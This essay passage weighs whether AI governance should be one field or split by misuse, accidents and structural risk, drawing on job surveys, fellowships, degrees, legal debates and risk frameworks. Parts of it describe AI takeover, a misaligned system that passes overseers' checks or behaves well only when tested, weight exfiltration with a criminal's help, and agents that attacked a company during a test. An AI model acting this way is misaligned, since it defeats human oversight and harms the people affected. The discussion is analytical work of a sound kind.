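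Narrower definitions remove even this overlap. The assessor tests whether a model can help with laboratory work, while the investigator tries to reproduce a fault. The assessor might brief security officials in secret, the investigator might write for a regulator who could end up in court, and the planner might present a forecast to a finance minister. If these all count as different skills, every pair of jobs scores 0/10, whereas the same pairs score 5/5 under the broad names in the left-hand column.

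The overlap also depends on how long the lists are. Someone who believed in a common core might add "knowing what current AI systems can do" to each job. That would raise the overlap between the assessor and the investigator to 3/9, or 33%, and the planner's overlap with each of them to 2/10, or 20%. A single figure for shared expertise therefore mostly reflects how someone chose to write the lists.

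The index also gives a skill that takes months to learn the same weight as one that takes years. Suppose that virology and machine learning each take four years to learn, and every other skill takes one. The assessor and the investigator would then have eight years of training each. Counting shared training once, they would have two years in common out of fourteen, so their overlap would fall from 25% to 14%. Similarly, five of the virologist advert's seven requirements could appear in an advert for an economist, but no economist would get the job, because the institute wants a doctorate in a field like virology or equivalent experience.

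For someone thinking of changing jobs, the time needed to learn the missing skills is more useful than the index. That time can depend on the direction of the move, whereas the index is the same in both directions. A machine-learning engineer might learn to analyse employment statistics fairly quickly, while a labour economist could take much longer to learn to trace a fault through a model's code.

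### What employers ask for

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much the expertise needed to address misuse, accident and structural risks overlaps. The existing surveys cover part of AI governance or AI safety and don't separate answers by kind of risk. A study could measure the overlap by collecting job adverts for work on each kind of risk, having several people sort the requirements using one list of skills, and reporting how often the sorters disagreed.

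The largest set of job adverts comes from privacy work, which often includes responsibility for AI. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 American privacy job adverts from the summer of 2025. It counted 1,030 mentions of communication and 856 of collaboration, more than for any technical skill. Cloud computing appeared in 599 adverts and the programming language Python in 96.

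Employers ask for good communication in adverts for almost everything, so this is weaker evidence for a large common core than it looks. Yener and colleagues also counted words by matching patterns in the text and did not check how accurately the matches captured what employers wanted. Artificial intelligence appeared in 51% of the postings, but the researchers acknowledge that, because they searched for privacy job titles, they can't tell whether a separate AI governance occupation is emerging elsewhere.

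The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries who do such jobs. Large companies can divide the work among several specialists, while small ones look for one person who understands AI, has experience in risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into company policy. A small company may combine these tasks only because it can't afford three salaries, so the combination is weak evidence that the skills belong together.

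The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 1,600 people from over 60 countries and covers the salaries of AI governance professionals for the first time. Both surveys probably over-represent people with a background in privacy, because the IAPP recruited respondents from its own community. The surveys are also unlikely to have reached many virologists or labour economists.

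Employers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI are a different group, and there is less information about what they want. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence, found "surprisingly little public and up-to-date information" about hiring in governance organisations. The fullest public account its author could find was Sam Clarke's 2023 *Some talent needs in AI governance*, for which Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring.

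The review sorts the skills for governance work into eight groups. Most are general, such as communication, political judgement and weighing evidence well, and the author notes that few jobs would require all eight. One group is specialist knowledge, and its examples are AI hardware, information security and the Chinese AI industry, none of which belongs to a single kind of risk. An expert on AI hardware might help keep chips from a terrorist group or verify a treaty that slows an arms race. If these examples are typical, employers already want specialists, but in subjects that are relevant to misuse, accidents and structural risks alike.

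### What fellowships and degrees teach

Fellowships, which give people a few months of supervised research or a work placement, are a common way into the field. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes fellows from various professions and disciplines, some of whom took on subjects entirely new to them. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) profiles fellows including a law student, a computer scientist and a former diplomat who had once built neural networks at NASA. People from different backgrounds can therefore enter the same programme, but the programmes chose these fellows partly for their ability to adapt.

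In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and counted how many had moved directly between each pair of programmes. The strongest links were among technical programmes and among governance programmes, with 13 people moving between the top pair on each side. Only four had moved between MATS, which is mainly technical, and Talos, a policy fellowship. This suggests that the two sides share less expertise than a common core would imply, but admissions preferences could produce the same pattern. The sample also included only people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay did not analyse what they had studied beforehand.

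Experienced professionals can find moving into AI safety difficult even when their skills seem relevant. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' work in areas such as law, policy and technology called it the most complicated career change they had made. The group was small and had chosen to make the change, and some of their difficulty may have come from how organisations recruit. Their experience is still a reason to doubt that general skills are enough to let people move freely.

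Several universities have designed degrees around a common core of expertise. The University of Oxford's *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, which expects its first students in 2027, combines law and politics with practical machine learning and a team project. Its stated aim is a "shared vocabulary" for legal, policy and technical teams, and students won't need a law degree. Imperial College London will also start a degree in 2027, combining technical training in AI with economics, law and governance, according to Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*. Leiden University's *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence (MSc)*, which began in 2026, teaches how AI systems work and fail, then applies political science to regulation, security and labour markets.

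*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argues for teaching ethics, law and policy at each technical stage, from collecting data to monitoring a finished system, instead of in separate courses. That would suit students who expect to work on accidents, but it is less obvious how students of unemployment would benefit from so much time on the technical stages.

These degrees are still unusual. Teaching Public Service's *We reviewed 200 public policy masters degrees. Only one teaches AI governance* covers the top 100 public affairs programmes in the United States and the top 100 in Europe. Only one programme, at Linköping in Sweden, had a compulsory course covering AI governance or ethics, though 27 offered an optional one. The review did not include law or computer science degrees, and the organisation has an interest in finding a gap because it promotes its own syllabus on digital government.

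The new courses show that universities think they can teach the core together and that students will pay for it, but not yet whether the training transfers. The Oxford and Imperial announcements mention no biology, so a graduate who wanted the virologist's job would still need years of training. A graduate who wanted to plan for job losses would be better prepared, especially one from Imperial, where economics is part of the degree.

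## What is lost if each kind of risk is handled alone?

Work on one AI risk can change the others, so specialists who never talk may undo each other's work, even if their jobs have no skills in common. This is a reason to keep AI governance together, in addition to shared expertise.

### Dafoe's case for a connected community

Dafoe argues for a community that works across policy areas because, as mentioned earlier, the areas interact and share technical developments. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe added that the areas involve similar trade-offs and that an insight from one is often useful in another.

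Dafoe's example was competition policy and great-power rivalry, which were already shaping each other. The essay doesn't explain how, but an official who wants to break up a dominant AI company might hear, for instance, that the country needs the company to keep up with a foreign rival. To judge that argument, both a competition lawyer and a security analyst would have to know how much a company's size matters in AI development. If small companies can match large ones, the case for protecting a national champion is much weaker.

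Dafoe made a similar point about managing the race between developers of advanced AI and making the technology safe. These two lines of work can be substitutes, meaning that progress on one reduces the need for the other. If rivals agreed to slow down, safety researchers would have more time. If making AI safe took little money or effort, a race would be less dangerous, because developers would gain little by skipping that work.

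The same two lines of work can also be complements, each making the other more valuable. A technical method for checking what a foreign data centre is doing achieves little without an agreement whose terms it can check, and countries may refuse to sign an agreement that nobody can verify. A funder who supports only one of these might get almost nothing for the money. Two funders in separate fields could each choose excellent projects by their own standards and still produce a verification method without the treaty it needs.

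Dafoe wanted people concerned about long-term risks to build a "metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated island. This is a clearer argument for many connections than for a single field, since separate fields can also work closely together. Dafoe also thought that the need for breadth depended on what AI turns out to be. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to emerge suddenly from one laboratory has reason to focus on the few groups that might build it, while someone who expects AI to spread through the economy like electricity needs to understand many more institutions and have more collaborators.

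### How better alignment could help the wrong people

A measure against one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give an example involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. If an AGI had goals its designers didn't intend, it might try to take control from humans, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. The usual remedy is alignment, in the narrow sense of getting the system to try to do what its designers or users want. But some of those people may want to become dictators, and they couldn't carry out a long plan with a system that ignored their instructions. Alignment might therefore prevent an AI takeover but make it possible for people to seize power using AGI.

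Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider objections to both halves of this dilemma. One objection to the takeover half is that extreme power may be no more useful to an AGI than moderate power, especially given the effort and risk of seizing it. They reply that a vastly superior system could seize power with little effort or risk, and that extra power is more useful for an open-ended goal like "maximize pleasure" than for a limited one like "have fun tonight". Another objection is that an AGI might act on a collection of habits triggered by different situations, without consistently pursuing any goal. They answer that such a capable system could probably plan, and that habits can also favour seeking power. They accept that some misaligned systems might be less dangerous than others.

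Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it gave weight to everyone whose interests count morally, no one would be left outside the group for it to harm on the group's behalf. Alignment can also be partial, perhaps enough to prevent a takeover without making misuse likely. Or it can be static, so that the system shares people's goals at one moment but doesn't follow later changes. This would make a long criminal plan harder, although the system could become misaligned as people's goals changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that nothing in the concept of alignment guarantees more misuse.

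They are more worried about the methods developers actually use. Companies train models on human feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to poisoners as well as pharmacists, and only the harmlessness training works to prevent misuse. Users can often get around that training with cleverly worded prompts or a little further training. Developers could try to build an AGI that resisted misuse, but customers may not want an assistant that refuses their requests. Some safety researchers also want systems that people can always correct, but people could use the same feature to redirect a system towards harm.

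Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the effect of alignment on misuse a "contingent empirical question". They find it plausible that some current methods increase the risk of misuse, but add that these methods may still be worth using if they prevent more harm than they enable. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, might have a smaller trade-off. Their argument is speculative, and they cover only a few techniques and don't estimate the size of either effect.

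Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that few people noticed the trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse partly because researchers tend to analyse these risks in isolation from their social context, which supports having a broad field. But they also list governance measures that would probably reduce both risks, including less racing between developers, independent risk assessments and clearer liability. Specialists in accidents and specialists in misuse could support the same liability bill without consulting each other, but someone choosing a training method would have more need to consult both, because a method that reduces one risk may increase the other.

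Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a similar conflict over AI that makes things up. Researchers worried about misinformation want models to do this less, but those worried about an AI takeover may object that the improvement also makes models more competent, and so better at deceiving the people who oversee them. Jha and colleagues haven't measured how often such conflicts occur, though they propose doing so. They acknowledge that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several aims, but they don't think anyone has shown that the aims are broadly compatible.

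Jha and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Dafoe. They want major conferences to have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, and they consider proposals to unify the safety and ethics literatures premature. Separate reviewers would probably be better at judging whether a paper achieves its own aim, but they would be worse at noticing when it undermines the aims of other research.

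### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publishing the weights affects misuse, accidents and the distribution of power at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these effects. It is guidance from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models.

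Publishing a model's weights spreads power beyond a few rich companies and countries, and lets outsiders check the developer's claims. It also lets malicious users remove safeguards where the developer can't see them, and nobody can recall the weights if the release turns out to be a mistake. Some accidents become more likely too, because people who customise a model with harmless data can weaken its safety training without meaning to, and a flaw in a popular model can spread to many products whose makers never install the fix.

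An expert on terrorism might therefore advise a developer to keep a model closed, while an expert on monopolies might advise publishing it. Neither is simply wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that closed models can also create a misuse risk, because a small group that controls very powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, in which developers publish a model only if it meets concrete, testable safety criteria. This is more sensible than a rule that every model must be open or closed. But if the criteria cover only safety, the people applying them will also make decisions about market power, probably without help from anyone who studies it. Tse and colleagues count reduced market concentration as a benefit of openness, but they leave systemic risks out of their list of dangers because they see no substantial evidence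 that openness makes them worse.

### A calculation for two offices

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when separate offices handle accidents and misuse. Before anyone acts, the expected loss (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) is 10 from accidents and 5 from misuse. The units could be billions of dollars a year. A new safety measure would reduce the expected loss from accidents to 6, but would also help some criminals.

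| Situation | Accident losses | Misuse losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Measure with a moderate side effect | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Measure with a severe side effect | 6 | 10 | 16 |

With the moderate side effect, the measure reduces total losses by 1, but an office concerned only with misuse would reject it because misuse losses rise from 5 to 8. With the severe side effect, the measure increases total losses by 1, but an office concerned only with accidents would adopt it because accident losses fall from 10 to 6. Because the measure reduces accident losses by 4, it is worth adopting as long as misuse losses stay below 9.

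If a separate office handles each risk and both must agree, they will block every measure that lowers one risk but raises the other, including the good ones. Some bad measures will get through if either office can act alone.

The offices could also bargain. With the moderate side effect, the accident office might spend 1 on safeguards that bring misuse losses back down to 5. Total losses, including the cost of the safeguards, would then be 12, and the misuse office would have no reason to object. But the accident office would have to know that such safeguards existed.

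Real offices also have to estimate these numbers. Suppose the accident office knows only that the measure will increase misuse losses by 2 to 6. The new total could be anything from 13 to 17, so the office can't tell whether the measure helps. To narrow the range, someone would need to understand both the measure and the criminals who might exploit it. Someone would also have to decide how to compare harms as different as a car crash and a rigged election.

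### When competition law meets AI safety

American competition law works somewhat like an office that counts only one kind of loss. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an engineering society's code of ethics, which barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court didn't need to decide that. The Supreme Court said that judges should ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that anyone who thinks an industry needs less competition should take the argument to Congress.

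This became a practical issue for AI in 2026. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked Congress whether rival developers could legally coordinate a slowdown. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That attempt tied competition policy to national security, much as in Dafoe's example. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges the four companies have already coordinated to slow development, potentially harming their paying customers.

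A joint slowdown by AI companies looks like a safety measure to someone worried about a reckless race, but a competition lawyer sees rivals agreeing to give customers less. The Trump administration took the lawyer's view, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates (a moat is business slang for whatever keeps new competitors out). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

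The critics could be right about the companies' motives even if a slowdown would prevent a disaster. Deciding whether to allow a slowdown requires estimating both how much danger it would remove and how much it would help the largest companies keep out smaller ones. A specialist in either subject can make only one of those estimates.

But the law's narrow test has a purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts, one of whom said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. An agency that accepted safety arguments would have to judge which ones were sound. Another expert thought that weighing competition against other benefits was beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise".

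### Problems that no specialist group owns

Some problems get missed because no specialist is responsible for looking for them. Paz argues that regulation often moves harm instead of removing it, for example from centralised systems to decentralised ones that fewer people are watching. Strict checks on a chatbot that a company hosts might lead fraudsters to download an open model instead. The office responsible for hosted chatbots would see fraud on them fall and report a success. Paz argues this in general terms and doesn't measure how much harm moves.

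Other problems arise when the risks from many small decisions accumulate. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add to what already exists. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that marginal risks can compound, even if each one looks acceptable. For instance, if each of 20 releases raised the risk by 1%, the risk would end up about 22% higher. A team that assesses one release at a time has no particular reason to calculate this total. It is also unclear who should be accountable if someone modifies an open model and uses it to cause harm.

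Specialists in different risks would often be advising the same people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, participants assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If the research community split into separate fields, the same minister might get separate reports on misuse, accidents and unemployment, each recommending a measure that made another problem worse, and would have to find the conflicts without much help.

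### Could committees, shared data or a regulator do the same job?

Specialists don't have to belong to the same field to coordinate. They could sit on joint committees, share data or work for a common regulator, which might avoid many of the mistakes described above. In the two-office calculation, a minister in charge of both offices could add up the losses.

The antitrust dispute also shows how specialists can handle a problem without merging their fields. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. For example, companies could describe a proposed safety agreement to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object. One expert suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts,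 so their views may not represent the profession. But their suggestions are practical, and none requires competition lawyers to become AI safety researchers.

These arrangements work best after someone has noticed that two risks are connected. A committee discusses what its members put on the agenda, and a database of AI accidents would show that a safety method had helped a fraudster only if someone had thought to collect information about fraud. A common regulator could weigh all the risks, but it would rely on outside researchers for many of its estimates and would have to hire people already trained to ask particular questions.

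Timing is another difficulty, because researchers may publish an alignment method long before any regulator considers it, and by then criminals can use it too. The researchers are in the best position to notice the danger early. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious people. A journal could require this without merging any fields, but authors and reviewers would need to know something about misuse, or the assessment would soon become a formality.

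A single field can teach its specialists about more than one kind of risk. An accident specialist who has taken a course on misuse is more likely to consider who might misuse a new method. A single field can also make it more practical to build a career studying how risks are connected. A young researcher who studied how alignment methods affect fraud might struggle to get a job if accident and misuse researchers each thought the work belonged to the other group.

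Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from benefits other than the findings, including the researchers' expertise, credibility and contacts. The general idea is plausible, although Dafoe was running a research centre at the time and had an interest in its being true. Dafoe expected detailed plans for the international control of AI to fail if written many years in advance, and thought it more useful to have people with varied expertise ready when an opportunity came. The precedent was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which depended on scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. A committee that meets a few times a year could make good use of such people but would have trouble producing them.

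A single field doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. A virologist and a labour economist could both call their work AI governance and never read each other's papers. Separate fields might also get much of the benefit by training a modest number of people in two of them. The number needed depends on how often a measure against one risk affects another, which nobody seems to have counted.

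## What would separate fields do better?

The most direct argument for separate fields is that misuse, accidents and structural risks call for different remedies. People who design different remedies may have little reason to share a field, though separate fields might miss some connections between risks.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. It groups risks by the factors that determine which remedy to choose.

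| Risk area | What drives the risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Restrict access, monitor users and protect the model from theft |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Improve training and oversight, and limit what the system can reach |
| Mistakes | The world is complex | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | A bespoke approach to each risk, often with new norms or institutions |

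The usual three-part scheme would call both misalignment and mistakes accidents. Shah and colleagues separate them by whether the system knows that it is causing harm its developer didn't intend. They use "know" loosely, so that it includes a bias the system picked up in training. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without realising that the line needs maintenance. A misaligned system might give an answer that it knows is wrong but that passes its overseers' checks. Testing should catch many mistakes, but it is less reliable against a system that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

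Misuse and misalignment also lead to different work. Specialists in misuse ask what an attacker could do with a model, test whether the model has the necessary abilities, and decide who may use it. Specialists in misalignment look for ways to supervise a system that may be more capable than its supervisors. They also treat the system as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security.

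Shah and colleagues still warn that many real cases will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle its weights out of the company. They advise applying the remedies from both areas, and leave remedies designed for combinations to future work. Some remedies, including monitoring and access controls, are already on both lists.

### Who takes on structural risk?

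Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them much less likely. They also leave out structural risks, since each one often needs its own approach and an AI developer can do less about them. Google DeepMind, for example, can decide who uses its models but can't write the rules for its competitors. Technical work may still help with structural risks. If developers learn to align a model with any target they choose, governments could hold models to standards too vague to express in code.

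This is a sensible division of labour for a technical paper, but it works partly because the specialists in misuse and misalignment work for the same company. Thirty people, including Dafoe, signed a single plan. Independent fields would have no common manager to notice a risk that none of them covered. Leaving out structural risk is also harmless only if somebody outside the company is working on it.

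A supporter of division could argue for a separate field of structural risk, with its own funders and journals, because a subject that everyone in a broad field should consider may get nobody's full attention. However, if each structural risk needs its own approach, a single field may not be enough. The people who could stop AI from making nuclear war more likely are different from those who could help young writers find work, and neither group would have much use for the other's solutions.

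### The law of the horse

Lawyers have argued about a similar question since 1996, when Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, spoke at a conference on cyberspace law. The organisers had asked him to talk about property in cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) compared that topic to a course on the law of the horse.

Courts hear many cases about horses, because people sell them, race them, get kicked by them and pay vets to treat them. Easterbrook thought a course collecting these cases would be shallow and miss the principles that unify the law. He argued that even students planning to enter the horse trade would do better to study property, commercial transactions and torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence), with examples about cucumbers and cats as well as horses.

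Easterbrook also worried about dilettantism. Lawyers who knew little about computers would make false predictions about them, then recommend laws based on those predictions. He included himself, and expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date within five years. Even the law on photocopying was unsettled, since nobody could say in general when researchers might copy articles from expensive journals. He wanted lawmakers to develop sound rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

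The same objection seems to apply to AI governance. Voice-cloning fraud, faulty medical software and falling wages for translators all involve AI, much as selling a horse and being kicked by one both involve horses. An expert on fraud might learn more from older telephone and postal frauds than from studying translators' wages.

Easterbrook's objection also applies to separate AI fields. A field of AI misuse would cover both voice cloning and engineered viruses, which have hardly more in common than horse sales and horse kicks. If we accepted his argument, we would study each problem within criminology, medicine or labour economics, and there would be no AI fields.

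### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, accepted in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that a specialised subject should illuminate the whole of the law, and argued that cyberspace does.

Lessig argued that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical design of the world. Online, the architecture is code. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling pornography to children works fairly well in shops. In the 1990s, a website's operator couldn't see who was visiting. A government that wanted the same result online might encourage browsers that identify users who are minors. It could also encourage digital identity cards, but these might reveal much more than age and allow much more control.

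Junk email illustrates how the four constraints interact. The design of early email let advertisers send messages through other people's servers at almost no cost. Volunteers responded with blacklists of servers that allowed this. One list included MIT, so Hewlett-Packard, which used the list, stopped accepting MIT's mail. MIT prepared to block Hewlett-Packard's mail in return. Lessig thought it would be simpler to pass a law that made junk mail less profitable, for instance by requiring senders to label it. Reaching that conclusion required some knowledge of software, advertising and law.

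Lessig did not think every specialised area would teach something general, and he denied defending the law of the horse. AI governance would therefore need a general lesson of its own. One candidate is that a developer can now constrain millions of people by training a model to refuse certain requests. This is regulation by code in Lessig's sense, except that the developer can't fully predict what the code will do. The lesson matters for misuse and accidents, but would be less helpful to an economist who studies wages.

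### How lawyers apply the dispute to AI

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues much as Easterbrook does that general rules about wrongs, contracts and crimes can handle most problems caused by AI, including deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and defamation by chatbots. Laws written for one technology tend to favour large companies, which have the most reason to influence them, and agencies struggle to keep the rules up to date. Huddleston (2025), in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, reaches a similar conclusion about free speech and would reserve special laws for truly new questions and for cases where existing law stops people from using AI to express themselves.

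These arguments are most convincing for familiar harms. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and compensation may be a reasonable remedy for defamation but would be inadequate after an engineered pandemic.

*The Law of the European Horse* (De Conca, 2025) criticises Easterbrook's alternative, which was to make rules clearer, create new property rights for the internet, and develop technical standards for collecting copyright payments automatically. De Conca thinks the technical suggestions now look outdated or naive. More importantly, De Conca argues that lawmakers couldn't clarify the rules without first understanding how technology affects the law in general, which is what scholars of law and technology study.

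A newer difficulty is that almost every branch of law now involves technology. *What lies outside the law of the horse?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, suggests defining the field of law and technology by how people frame their questions. A specialist in the field focuses on the technology, while a criminal lawyer may need to understand a piece of software but cares mainly about who is liable. By this standard, an economist who treats AI as one of many influences on wages belongs in labour economics, and one who asks what is distinctive about AI's influence belongs in AI governance.

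### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach some of Easterbrook's conclusions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society gradually, because organisations take time to change. They want to handle its risks mostly by strengthening defences and institutions that society already has.

Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against misuse mainly outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords). The attacker combines many harmless-looking tasks and is the only one who sees the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which companies already use against human attackers. Against biological attacks, they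 would screen people who buy dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that companies will cause accidents by neglecting safety to compete. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did this until regulation made them bear the costs. They see self-driving cars as a recent success, because Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They conclude that this kind of competition arises within particular sectors and needs sector-specific rules. They acknowledge that social media went differently. Companies competed to build more absorbing feeds, researchers struggled to prove which harms the feeds caused, and regulators were slow to act.

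None of this is an argument for dividing AI governance by kind of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the same defences would limit the damage from both criminals and misaligned AI, and they want less fragmentation among researchers who disagree about AI. They would, however, divide authority among several regulators, ideally competing to some extent, instead of putting one in charge of everything. They would also take some problems out of AI governance altogether, such as bioterrorism, which they consider no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

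*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but rejects their reasoning, because even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety, according to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Thompson argues that even developers can't foresee which dangerous abilities an AI system will acquire, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

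The Hugging Face break-in supports the critics on one important point. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system with dangerous habits would fail tests in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But the attack was much like a human one, and better versions of the ordinary defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped it.

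In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would gain little time, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves. But they concede that this requires many decision makers to work together, which the US government does badly. That difficulty counts against dividing the work further.

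Their position has since become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call for serious reforms to existing institutions as well as a broad range of defences. If the institutions need serious reform, it isn't enough to hand each risk to the institution that deals with its older version.

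### Deeper knowledge

Researchers in separate fields might know more about their subjects. Legal Planet's *The Horse Manifesto* (2015) defends legal fields organised by subject, partly for this reason. Legal scholars could once apply simple economic models almost anywhere, but economists now do more empirical work, which requires close attention to the facts of a particular area. Likewise, someone who wants to measure how much AI helps fraudsters needs to know how victims report fraud and how banks record it. A researcher who moves from fraud to viruses and then to wages may never learn enough about any of these subjects.

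Defenders of a broad field can reply that depth requires specialists, but not separate fields. The newsletter essay on the law of the horse distinguishes an engineer's expertise from the literacy a lawyer needs to ask sensible questions about technology. AI, Law, and Otter Things suggests that basic literacy also helps people recognise when to consult an expert. A broad field could expect its members to be experts in one risk and literate in the others.

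### Clearer responsibility

A funder who pays for a field that studies AI fraud knows whom to question if nobody anticipates a new type of fraud. In a broad field, each group can assume that another was watching for it. Clear assignments also help outside research. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that organisations using AI manage the risks of their own uses but not systemic risks. For example, a hospital can check whether its software gives patients the right dose, but it can't do much about the national market for nurses.

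The same essay contains a good reply. If each organisation looks after one component, they may all reduce hazards (possible sources of harm) without reducing the harm itself. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities responded to the broken levees with a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, so a city could still be in danger even if a field of levee safety did its job perfectly.

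Responsibilities can also be hard to separate by kind of risk. Car makers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, whether or not the contract forbids it, so their accident specialists can't leave all misuse to someone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies this point to chatbots, whose safety training can weaken in very long conversations that developers didn't anticipate. Some users have reported harm to their mental health, and it would be hard to say whether they had misused the chatbot or suffered an accident.

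Much of this argument is about agencies and companies, which, unlike fields, can have legal duties. A government can divide those duties without splitting researchers into separate fields.

### Recommendations people can act on

Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, complains that international meetings on AI cover so much that the discussion becomes shallow, and that people misunderstand one another because they have different risks in mind. Hung recommends specialised groups and smaller conferences, for example on the fairness of algorithms or the privacy of training data, because people can agree more easily about a smaller problem. Their recommendations are also likely to be more useful. A company can act on advice to filter suspicious emails, but not on a statement that AI should be safe.

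Hung would keep the broad meetings, however, because participants still need them to set priorities and the smaller groups would report to them. Hung also wants each group to include governments, companies, academics and campaigners, which would be harder to arrange if they belonged to separate fields.

Fairness and the privacy of training data aren't kinds of risk in the three-part scheme. Advice about them can be specific because they are small topics, whereas a field of AI misuse would still have to cover everything from fake invoices to nerve gas. One broad field with twenty small working groups might give more practical advice than three separate fields without such groups.

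### Dividing by sector instead

Another way to divide AI governance is by sector, such as medicine or finance. The table gives a hypothetical harm for each combination of risk and sector. A field of AI misuse would cover the first row, and a field of AI in medicine would cover the medicine column.

| Kind of risk | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A clinic uses AI to invent patients and bill insurers | A fraudster clones a customer's voice to empty an account |
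| Accident | A system recommends a dangerous dose | A trading system misreads a price and sells everything |
| Structural | Hospitals cut junior posts to match cheaper rivals, and fewer doctors get trained | Banks adopt similar models, and all sell at once in a crisis |

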